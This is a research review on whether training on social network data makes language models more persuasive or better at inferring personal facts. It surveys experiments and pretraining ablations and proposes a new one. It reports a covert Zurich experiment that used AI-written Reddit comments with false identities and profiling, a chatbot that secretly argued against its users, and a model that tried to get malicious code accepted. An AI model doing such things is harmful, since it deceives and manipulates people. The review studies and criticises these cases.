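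Social network data would most plausibly help a model persuade by teaching it about people. If a chatbot changes minds about rail fares mainly by listing facts about them, it can learn those facts from newspapers and government reports. A model that was worse at guessing ages and occupations would probably lose little of this kind of persuasiveness. However, none of these experiments changed the pretraining data, so they can't rule out that models learn something else useful from posts, such as how to answer an objection.

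### From the experiment to the campaign

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the words costs almost nothing, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI does little to reduce.

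Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI had changed votes in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. In one campaign, 1.7% of the voters who received messages from a chatbot replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters messaged. But according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, some campaigns used the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

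Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did about four points better than their polls in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the format that worked in the experiments was conversation, not advertising.

People may also be more guarded when they know a chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 policy issues on which AI had previously been especially persuasive. Telling participants that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue by an estimated two points or more.

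*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on everyday use. Kalla assigned 3,160 people to different groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used a normal chatbot, and a third used the normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

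Kalla concludes that experiments like Hackenburg and colleagues' probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an open attempt to persuade them. That seems right about today's campaigns. The strongest reply is that this limits how many people chatbots reach, not how well they persuade, as the single conversation in the same experiment confirms. Their reach could grow quickly, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. If a company tilted its chatbot the same way for all its users, a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election.

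Linch adds that experiments may understate how persuasive models can be, because ethics rules prevent researchers from letting models lie freely. But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined.

### Relationships, fraud and manipulation

That broad definition includes much that the experiments leave out. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through reasons, and manipulation, which leaves people unable to understand their own motives when they look back. A conversation full of facts about housing policy is mostly an attempt at rational persuasion, even if some of the facts are wrong. Researchers have tested flattery, guilt and false urgency much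 less.

The experiments also paired strangers for a few minutes. People are often most influenced by someone they have known for years, and a chatbot that someone confides in every night might gain similar influence. Kalla's study lasted eight weeks, but its chatbot argued about one policy and didn't try to win the user's trust. A companion chatbot that remembered a user's divorce and money troubles would have much more personal information to use than six demographic facts.

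Fraud depends on knowing the target too. AISI lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand their recruitment. In one of the institute's own tests, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. To pass for someone's colleague, an impostor needs to know who the colleague is, what the two are working on and how they usually write to each other. A long list of facts is little help with this. A model can learn much of what it needs by reading their posts at the time of the attack, whether or not its training data included any posts.

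## Does training on social network data make models more persuasive?

The direct evidence comes from post-training models on posts together with some record of how people responded. Likes and replies give some indication of whether a post worked, which its text alone doesn't show.

The main experiment used companies' tweets. Suppose a bakery tweets "We open at 9 on Sunday and will have cinnamon rolls" and gets 12 likes. Three weeks later it tweets "Sunday, 9 am: cinnamon rolls straight from the oven" and gets 240. Both tweets come from the same account and mean nearly the same thing, so the difference in likes may be due to the wording. A model trained on enough of these pairs might learn what makes one wording more appealing than another.

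Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) built 1.57 million such pairs in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They collected 180 million tweets by businesses, then discarded replies, very short tweets, tweets with fewer than four likes, tweets from before 2015, and accounts that often posted news. That left 3.9 million tweets from 2,245 accounts. The two tweets in a pair had to be similar in meaning, posted at most 45 days apart, and have very different numbers of likes. Each tweet could appear in up to 20 pairs. Some pairs also differed in their images, and some came from two national accounts of the same company.

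### Small models against larger ones

The researchers trained Vicuna-1.5, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, to predict how popular a tweet would be and to write a tweet that would get a given number of likes. They also used the pairs to train it to choose the more popular tweet and to rewrite the less popular one as the more popular one. The first column of results below comes from pairs of tweets by companies that were not in the training data.

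| Model | Chose the more popular tweet | Rating of the tweets it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, no extra training | 50.9% | 877 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.7% | 1187 |
| GPT-4 | 55.1% | 1213 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 1251 |
| Vicuna 13B, trained on single tweets | 76.1% | 1195 |
| Vicuna 13B, also trained on pairs | 77.3% | 1293 |
| 7B model, also trained on pairs | 68.0% | 1099 |

Guessing would score 50% in the first column, so the original Vicuna could not usefully predict which tweet people would like, and even GPT-4o did only a little better. Training raised Vicuna's accuracy to 77%. The pairs added little to this accuracy, since a version trained only on single tweets and their likes scored 76%. They helped more with writing, raising the rating by 98 points.

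Another language model produced those ratings by comparing two tweets at a time and picking the one it predicted would do better. The researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. The companies' own less popular tweets rated 979 and their more popular ones 1357.

The ratings are much weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. Singh and colleagues trained the judge on the same tweets as the model, using the same method, and also on the test tweets. Two models with the same training will tend to favour the same wording, whether or not people prefer it. The trained Vicuna's lead over GPT-4o is only 42 points, equivalent to winning 56% of comparisons, and this shared bias could account for all of it. In the version published at a conference in 2025, Singh and colleagues reply that the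 judge's rankings agree with their human tests.

In a side experiment, Singh and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the model learned to call the less popular tweet the winner. If it had learned this reversed pattern as well as a model trained on the correct labels learns the true one, it would have been right about 20% of the time on the real test, but it was right 38% of the time. They conclude that pretraining had already given the model some sense of what people like, which the reversed training didn't fully overwrite. The experiment can't show whether that sense came from social networks, novels or advertising copy.

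### The human tests

The human tests measured how well the trained model predicted people's reactions to other text. None measured whether people changed their minds after reading the model's own text.

In one test, models predicted whether users of a company's app had voted for or against AI-written captions for their social media posts. The original Vicuna, given five examples, predicted 49% of the votes correctly. The best trained version predicted 63%, compared with 61% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-4o. In another test, which used data from an Anthropic experiment, models predicted how much people would agree with a claim after reading an argument for it. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual opinions from 0.07 to 0.47, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4o.

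The second result may be less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's arguments were about social issues, which are very different from companies' tweets, but the models also saw each person's initial opinion. People's opinions seldom change much after one argument, so a model could probably do well by repeating the initial opinion, and the comparison doesn't include a score for doing that.

The training also helped Vicuna predict which of a company's blog posts would attract the most visitors. It sorted 68.8% of the posts into the correct one of three groups, up from 49.7%, while GPT-4 sorted 70.4% correctly when given more examples. These gains show that training on tweets helped with other tasks. But Singh and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on an unrelated prediction task, so some of the improvement may just come from practice at predicting reactions in the required format.

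### What a like measures

People can like a tweet because it's funny, because they already agree with it, or because they are fond of the company, and none of these requires them to change their minds. Singh and colleagues justify calling their subject persuasion instead of engagement by pointing out that models rank in much the same order on the tweet tasks as on the others. That is weak support, because a generally better model would tend to do better on both even if likes had nothing to do with persuasion.

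Likes are also a noisy measure of a tweet's appeal. The number of likes is the number of people who saw the tweet multiplied by the share of them who liked it:

likes = views × like rate

Suppose 500 people saw the bakery's first tweet and 10,000 saw the second. If 2.4% of viewers liked each tweet, the first would get 12 likes and the second 240, as in the example, even though they were equally appealing. Pairing tweets by the same author removes most of the effect of fame, but a celebrity may have shared the second tweet, or the platform's ranking system may have shown it to more people.

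Singh and colleagues checked one source of luck, the time of posting. In their final dataset, the hour and day of the week explained only 1.3% of the variation in an account's likes, down from 11% before filtering. Posting time is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in likes within most pairs, but news events or the platform's ranking still could. The pairs also aren't always close in meaning. In one pair from a university, the tweet with fewer likes suggests things to do after exams, while the one with more likes recommends hot springs near the campus, so the difference may come from the topic rather than the wording.

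Randomised tests avoid most of these problems. The news site Upworthy used to show different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers, and recorded views and clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used these records to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Its accuracy at choosing the headline with more clicks rose from 53.7% to 86.5%. Opus 5.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, got 72.1% without this training. The test used the pair of headlines with the clearest difference from each experiment, so accuracy would be lower on closer pairs. Still, the result leaves little doubt that a small model can learn which wording attracts people.

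It also learned this from a publisher's records, without any social network posts. Jung and An note that readers may click on clickbait they dislike, so clicks have the same basic weakness as likes.

The best evidence that engagement signals improve a model's own writing comes from Meta. Facebook advertisers often try several texts for one ad while keeping the image and targeting the same. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) used the resulting click rates to train a reward model, then trained an ad-writing model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. A ten-week test in 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either this model or one that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with the click-trained model, equivalent to a rise from 3.0% to 3.2%.

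Those advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from giving it more to choose from. The training did make the model more persuasive in the sense of getting people to click, but that is much easier than getting them to reconsider a political view, such as their position on the minimum wage.

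### r/ChangeMyView as training data and as a test

The deltas that posters on r/ChangeMyView award are a better measure of persuasion than likes, but they are rare. Tan and colleagues' collection contains 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments after cleaning, or about one for every 87 comments, according to *ARGUS* (2026). Many of these came at the end of a long exchange, where it's hard to tell which comment changed the poster's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used only posts where a direct reply had won a delta without further discussion, and found 2,262 of them.

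A delta can also mean different things. *Change My View?* separates complete reversals from cases where the poster qualified their view or only conceded a good point, and all of these can earn a delta. A model trained on deltas alone would treat them as equal successes.

OpenAI has used the forum to test how persuasive its models are, including GPT-4o and o1. These tests don't show where the ability came from. The old threads are public, so models may have trained on them, and a model could then score well partly by repeating arguments that had already persuaded people there.

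### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on the forum itself, without telling its users. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions. In the generic version, the models received only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a GPT-4o model the team had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

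Each version produced 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that nobody later deleted.

| Author of the comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th |
| AI, fine-tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th |
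| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – |

This experiment comes closest to testing whether training on persuasive posts makes a model better at persuading people. The model trained on such posts did about half as well as the generic version. The comparison isn't clean, because the generic replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the fine-tuned model was GPT-4o alone. The other models may have written most of the successful generic replies. The confidence intervals also overlap slightly.

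Still, there are good reasons to expect little gain from imitation. GPT-4o could probably already argue better than most of the people whose comments it was trained to imitate. If much of its advantage came from supplying a lot of information, learning to write like a forum user could have reduced that advantage. The training examples also included only successful comments, so the model had no unsuccessful ones from which to learn which features made the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from imitation, though their reward model did help.

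The experiment was also ethically objectionable. The posters had not agreed to take part and could not refuse, and the personalised version profiled them without their knowledge. Some of the accounts claimed false identities. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, a researcher checked every comment before it was posted, and the team planned to tell the forum once the experiment was over, but none of these steps gave the posters a choice.

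The researchers justify their approach by arguing that people in paid experiments know they are being observed, which may change how they respond. This is a limitation of the other studies, but the team could have asked the forum's moderators for permission, or let users opt out, without revealing which comments came from AI.

The experiment also makes newer data from the forum harder to use. *I understand your perspective* (2026) points out that Tan and colleagues' collection predates 2016, so people wrote all of it. A collection from 2025 would include AI-written comments that had earned deltas, and none of the users who received them had raised a suspicion that AI wrote them.

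### Training on arguments from elsewhere

If training on persuasive text from other sources also makes models more persuasive, removing social network posts from post-training would do little to limit persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset from Anthropic. The dataset, which doesn't rely on likes or deltas, pairs claims with arguments for them, some written by people and some by language models, and records how much each argument changed readers' opinions.

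The researchers randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups. Everyone rated their agreement with ten political claims, read a text about each one, and rated the claims again. One group read texts the model wrote after an earlier stage of training on other web text, and their ratings shifted by an average of 0.103 on the study's own scale. Another group read texts the same model wrote after it had also trained on the arguments, and their ratings shifted by an average of 0.178.

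To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation:

d = (0.178 − 0.103) / 0.254 = 0.30

If the shifts followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person from the second group would have moved more than one from the first about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had no effect. So the training helped, but differences between individuals mattered far more than which model's writing they read. The advantage was largest among people who started out least in favour of the claims.

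Another group read texts by a model that had also been trained with preference optimisation. This training used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' opinions much more than the other, and taught the model to favour the stronger one. The extra gain was d = 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, but with about 175 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.24, so a modest benefit remains possible. Singh and colleagues had a similar result with tweets. Their preference-optimised model rated 1283, slightly below the 1293 of ordinary fine-tuning.

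Part of the 0.30 gain may come from learning the format, because only the later training stage taught the model to write an argument for a given claim. A comparison model trained on dull arguments would have shown whether it did. GPT-4's texts shifted opinions no more than a neutral sentence stating the claim, even though the researchers asked for persuasive text and supplied personal facts about each reader. In most other experiments, models like GPT-4 do persuade people, so something about the texts or the measurement was unusual. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, and they measured opinions only immediately after people read the texts.

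### Practising on a simulated listener

A developer may not need persuasive text to train a model to persuade. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The model argued for a claim, and a larger Llama model playing the listener rated its agreement from 1 to 7. The training rewarded the smaller model when that rating went up.

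In three-round conversations, the training raised the average gain with this listener from 0.21 points to 0.38. It also raised the gain with two listeners not used in the training, from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5 7B. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without this training, had a gain of 1.27 with the original listener, so the training didn't make up for the difference in size.

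r/ChangeMyView was one of four sources for the roughly 2,700 training examples. The others were Anthropic's dataset, the site debate.org and a collection of claims from other debate websites. But the posts mainly supplied topics to argue about, and the feedback came from the simulated listener. A list of claims from newspaper editorials would probably have worked as well. *ToMAP* (2025) uses a similar reward and aims to train persuasion without much labelled data.

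Simulated listeners may not respond like people. The same untrained model shifted Mistral's opinion more than six times as far as Llama's, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the listener. Cheng and You had 45 people review conversations, and the reviewers generally found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the trained model would persuade the reviewers themselves.

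### Is social network data special?

The main advantage of social network data is quantity. Anthropic and Hackenburg et al. had to recruit people to find out which arguments worked, while social networks routinely record millions of reactions. Platforms also know how many people saw each post and can run randomised tests on their own users, as Meta did with ads. An outside developer with a copy of old tweets has much less informative data.

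The evidence doesn't show that training on posts makes models better at changing minds than training on other sources. Models changed people's attitudes more after training on arguments from an experiment, and also when they used a reward model built from experimental conversations. The gains from training on tweets and Facebook ads were in likes and clicks, and the one model trained on winning Reddit comments did worse than models without that training. No study has trained the same model on equal amounts of posts and other persuasive text and compared how the two versions affect people, so posts could still turn out to be better or worse.

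A model's existing ability may matter more than the source of its training examples. Imitating good arguments helped a small model that had not learned to write them, but seems not to have helped GPT-4o, which could already argue more persuasively than most of the people it was imitating. This would also explain why a strong model improves more from feedback on its own arguments than from more examples of human ones.

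Leaving social network data out of post-training would therefore only weakly limit persuasion, because a developer who wanted a persuasive model could train one in several other ways. But all these experiments began with pretrained models, which had probably already learned from a great many posts. The experiments measure what extra training adds, not how persuasive a model would be if it had never learned from social networks.

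## What happens when social network data is left out of pretraining?

No published study has removed social network data from a model's pretraining and tested how well the model infers personal facts or persuades people. Several groups have removed such data but tested other abilities. One of them, the Allen Institute for AI, has released its models, so other researchers could test at least some of this themselves.

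### Why finished models can't settle it

It's hard to tell from existing models what leaving out Reddit does, because the models differ in other ways too. The Allen Institute's first OLMo model trained on a dedicated Reddit source, but OLMo 2 did not. If OLMo 2 were better at guessing people's jobs, the cause could be its different web text, longer training or newer design, and any of these could hide a loss from leaving out the Reddit source. Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because most companies don't disclose what else they changed.

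An ablation avoids this problem by changing only the data. But if both models are trained on the same number of tokens, other text has to replace the posts, and the result depends on what that text is. A model trained on blogs instead of Reddit might lose very little, while one trained on patents might lose more.

### The DataDecide models

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models to learn how well small experiments predict which training data will suit a larger model. They combined 25 data mixtures, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds (a seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data). Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models read 100 billion tokens. One mixture is Dolma 1.7, a later version of the Dolma corpus, and another is Ai2's "No Reddit" version of it, which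 leaves out only the Reddit subset. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute's short name.)

This pair is the closest to a clean test of Reddit's effect in pretraining, but the two training mixtures differ very little. Reddit made up about 3% of the earlier version of Dolma. At that share, a one-billion-parameter model would be trained on roughly 3 billion tokens of Reddit posts, presented as separate documents without author names. The model trained without Reddit would get 3 billion more tokens from the other sources, mostly web pages.

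Magnusson and colleagues scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests, mainly of school knowledge and common sense. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most relevant of these, a set of 38,000 questions about everyday social situations. In one question, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell a secret, and the model has to choose why. The correct answer is to keep others from hearing. None of the ten tests measures attribute inference or persuasion, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to tell a nurse from a teacher by their posts.

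*DataDecide* doesn't report separate scores for the models trained with and without Reddit data. Ai2 released those scores only as a raw file of 1.41 million rows. The closest published result is still Ai2's trial for OLMoE, in which adding Reddit data brought no consistent gains.

### How large would a difference have to be?

Anyone who works out the difference from that file will have to allow for noise, because models trained on the same data with different seeds get different scores. At the largest size, Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs could reach 2 points on most tests. With three runs per mixture, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is then:

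2 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 1.63 points

To be significant at the 5% level, a difference must exceed 2.78 times the standard error, or about 4.5 points. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because six runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A 3-point gap on SocialIQA could therefore easily be chance.

Even if removing Reddit lowered scores by 4.5 points, the experiment would detect the loss only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 6 points, which would be a large effect for 3% of the training text. Detecting a one-point loss as reliably would take about 64 runs per mixture. These figures assume run-to-run variation of 2 points, the top of the range, so less noisy tests could reveal smaller effects.

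Checking all ten tests for a difference also raises the chance of a false positive. If Reddit data had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the 5% significance threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Removing other sources

A drop in a model's common-sense score after removing social text is weak evidence that social text particularly helps common sense, unless removing other text causes a smaller drop. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. They sorted the 22 sources of the Pile, a public corpus, into nine groups. For each group, they pretrained a model without it, then trained that model to answer questions and tested it on 27 datasets. The table shows how some scores changed relative to those of a model trained on the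 whole corpus.

| Text removed | Share of the corpus | Common-sense questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1% | −3.5% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −4.4% | −0.3% |
| Books | 7% | −6.5% | −2.7% |
| Legal | 9% | −2.6% | −0.6% |
| Biomedical (PubMed) | 15% | −5.9% | −1.2% |
| Code and maths | 19% | −5.8% | −0.1% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −8.0% | −4.8% |

Removing biomedical text lowered common-sense scores more than removing social text did. Medical papers probably don't teach more common sense than conversations do, so something else must explain much of the pattern. All nine removals lowered common-sense scores, which would happen if the model trained on the whole corpus had scored unusually well by chance. The researchers trained only one model per removal, so they couldn't check this. Removing social text also raised scores on academic questions by 3.5%, as much as it lowered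 common-sense scores.

The experiment has two other weaknesses for this purpose. Longpre and colleagues didn't replace the text they removed, so the larger removals also shrank the corpus. And the Pile has no dedicated collection of Reddit posts, so its social group is a poor substitute for one.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) compares a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text with models trained on other corpora. The model beat most of the others on tests of scientific and school knowledge, but on three tests of common sense it did significantly worse than models trained on ordinary web text or on the Pile. SocialIQA, which the paper also used, was not one of the three. The paper suggests that the model did worse because its corpus has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports. Leaving out most of what ordinary people write online may therefore reduce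 a model's everyday knowledge, but that writing includes far more than social network posts.

### The posts that remain in web text

Deleting a Reddit subset does not remove the posts that Common Crawl captured. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a trained classifier to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by format. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the text, and personal blogs made up 22.9%. If comments and forums had the same share of Dolma's web text, they would add about 190 billion tokens, more than twice the Reddit subset. The "No Reddit" models in DataDecide were probably still trained on a lot of text in which people argue and talk about themselves.

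Filters for picking good web pages also change this share, often by more than Reddit's whole contribution. Wettig and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each, chosen in different ways from the same web text.

| How they chose the text | Comments and forums | SocialIQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cleaning only | 8.3% | 49.9 |
| Changing the mix of formats | 6.2% | 47.4 |
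| Filter favouring educational pages | 4.4% | 47.9 |
| Filter favouring text like chatbot conversations | 12.4% | 50.7 |

The two models trained on fewer comments than the baseline scored lower, and the one trained on more scored higher, as we'd expect if training on comments improves social reasoning. But the largest gap in the table is only 3.3 points, each score appears to come from a single run, and the filters also changed much else about the training data. When the researchers adjusted topics as well as formats, aiming for the same mix of formats as in the second row, the score was 49.3 instead of 47.4. These two models had about the same share of comments, but their scores differed by 1.9 points, more than half of the largest gap.

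### Tracing social reasoning through training

Another approach is to watch an ability develop during pretraining. Psychologists test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, with stories about false beliefs. In one story, a boy leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, his mother moves it to a green one while he is out, and the child taking the test has to predict where the boy will look for it.

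In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open models 192 versions of such stories. In some versions, the question was where a character goes to get the object, and in others it was where the character *thinks* the object is. When the question used "thinks", the models did better if the character's belief was false and worse if it was true. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned this pattern from ordinary usage, since people often write "he thinks" when they know he is wrong.

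The habit emerged during OLMo 2's pretraining, which included no dedicated Reddit source, so a model can evidently learn this much about how people describe beliefs without one. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues traced the habit only to a stage of training, not to a kind of text. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) lists, as a future experiment, testing which pretraining text improves theory of mind. That experiment should include true beliefs, because otherwise a model that has only learned the habit will appear to understand people.

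### Switching Reddit off after training

A modular design could avoid the expense of pretraining a second model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of general web text. They then trained separate modules on seven other datasets, including Reddit, for 50 billion tokens each. In the combined model, a component called a router chooses which modules process each token. Deleting a module removes everything the model learned from that module's data. When the researchers deleted the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. They don't report the same test for the Reddit module.

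One model was trained further on Reddit alone. Compared with the original web model, its average on nine common-sense and knowledge tests, including SocialIQA, fell from 68.7 to 64.7, and its score for writing poems fell from 47.8 to 8.6. These drops may not be specific to Reddit, because training on one narrow kind of text tends to make a model forget other things. Models trained further on only news, code or academic papers also scored much lower outside their subjects.

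Deleting the Reddit module and then testing personal inference would be quick. But the deletion also removes billions of parameters, so the fair comparison is with deleting a module trained on something else. The remaining model would also still have been trained on the comments and forum posts in general web text.

### Are one-billion-parameter models too weak?

Magnusson and colleagues point out that researchers can run new tests on the DataDecide models without further pretraining. For example, researchers could give the same email to the models pretrained with and without Reddit data, add "The person who wrote this works as a", and compare the probabilities each assigns to the right job.

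Small models trained with and without Reddit data could both be close to guessing. In Staab and colleagues' study of Reddit profiles, even the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 matched only about half of the labels. A one-billion-parameter model might do little better than always giving the most common answer. The two models would then score about the same, even if Reddit data made a large difference to larger models.

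Longpre and colleagues found a data effect that does not show up clearly in small models. They pretrained models on web text from different years and tested them on text from other years. Each year between the training and test text lowered the scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter models by 0.41 points on average. The drop was only 0.08 points for models with 20 million parameters, and the researchers did not find it significant.

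DataDecide's small models got nearly every problem wrong on two coding tests, so their accuracy couldn't show which training data was better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the models gave to correct answers, they could predict the better of two data mixtures about 80% of the time. The same change didn't help on two maths tests. Persuasion can't be measured this way, because people have to read what the model writes, and a model this small will probably argue badly whether or not it was trained on Reddit.

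An experiment on a small model could also overstate what a large model would lose without social network data. A larger model is trained on far more text of every kind, so it may learn from books and blogs what a small model could learn only from posts.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A convincing experiment would need models of at least seven billion parameters, pretrained from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. Six versions would separate the main possibilities:

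| Version | Social network data in pretraining |
|---|---|
| Complete | Whole threads, with author labels and vote counts |
| Shuffled authors | The same threads, with author labels reassigned at random |
| Shuffled votes | The same threads, with vote counts reassigned at random |
| Text only | The same threads, with both reassigned at random |
| Personal replacement | None, with blogs, letters and interviews instead |
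| Impersonal replacement | None, with reference works, reports and manuals instead |

Shuffling the author labels is better than deleting them because it keeps the length and format of the text the same. If the complete version inferred personal facts better than the shuffled one, the correct labels would be the reason. Comparing the text-only version with the one that replaces posts with other personal writing would show whether a model learns anything from posts that it doesn't learn from the other writing.

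The last two versions would also need web text without comments or forums. Wettig and colleagues' format classifier could remove most of them. On pages that a much larger model had labelled confidently, the classifier's labels matched the larger model's 92% of the time, but only 80% in its worst category. The researchers would have to estimate how many posts remained.

All six versions should then get the same post-training, with no social network posts in it. Post-training strongly affects persuasiveness, so even a small difference in it could hide the effect of the pretraining data. The inference tests should use emails, school essays and interviews from people whose personal details the researchers know. If the tests used Reddit posts, a model trained on Reddit might score higher just because its training data included the same slang.

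For persuasion, the number of participants each version needs depends on how much people's answers vary and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, and the aim is to detect a difference of 2 points between two versions:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450 people per version

Here 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Six versions would take 14,700 people, about a fifth as many as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. A 2-point difference would be substantial for one data source, since Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller effect from ten times as much pretraining computation. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 9,800 people per version.

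Asking people their opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers. If opinions before and after the conversation correlated at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers would remove 64% of the variance, and about 880 people per version would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. Every version should also use the same kind of conversation, since Dalmiere and colleagues note that persuasion scores aren't comparable between systems that differ in how interactive they are.

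More participants can't make up for too few training runs. If 2,450 people talked to a single model from each version, any difference could come from the two random seeds. The researchers would need several runs per version, with participants divided among them. Three would be enough only if the runs varied less than the noisiest ones in DataDecide. With three runs per version and a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, a difference would have to be about 1.8 points to be significant, before adding the noise from the participants.

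The experiment would take a large but not unprecedented amount of computing. Shi and colleagues pretrained their seven-billion-parameter web model in three days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 37,000 chip-hours. At that rate, three runs of each of the six versions would take about 660,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 820,000 for DataDecide.

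## What else does social network data change in a model?

A developer deciding whether to train on social network data will also care about effects unrelated to persuasion or personal facts. Training on posts might make a model worse at reasoning or more likely to help with harmful requests. The model might also learn things that are rare in edited text, such as slang or the many forms of abuse.

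### The "brain rot" experiment

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), in which Xing, Hong and colleagues continued pretraining four finished chat models on tweets. One set of training data contained tweets of fewer than 30 tokens that had each drawn more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and the other contained tweets of more than 100 tokens that had drawn none. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and the researchers also tried mixtures of the two. They then retuned every model on 5,000 instruction-and-answer examples, because training on either set had made the models worse at following instructions.

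As the share of short, popular tweets in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, Llama 3 8B's score on school science questions fell from 72.1 to 57.2. The other three models lost between 3.9 and 6.7 points. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and much of Llama's loss seems to come from skipping it, because about three quarters of its wrong answers contained no reasoning. When the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning, the gap between training on the two sets of tweets was only 4.6 points.

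Both sets are social network data, so a developer can't use this comparison to decide whether to leave tweets out. Two extra runs, one on ordinary web text and one on randomly chosen tweets, are more useful for that. The table shows Llama's scores out of 100. In the last column, a higher score means the model complied with more harmful requests.

| Further pretraining | Reasoning | Using long documents | Harmful requests |
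|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on random tweets hurt reasoning no more than training on web text did. About half of the 20 points that Llama lost after training on popular tweets may therefore have come from further pretraining a finished chat model on almost any text. But random tweets lowered scores more than web text did on the other two tests, especially the one with long documents.

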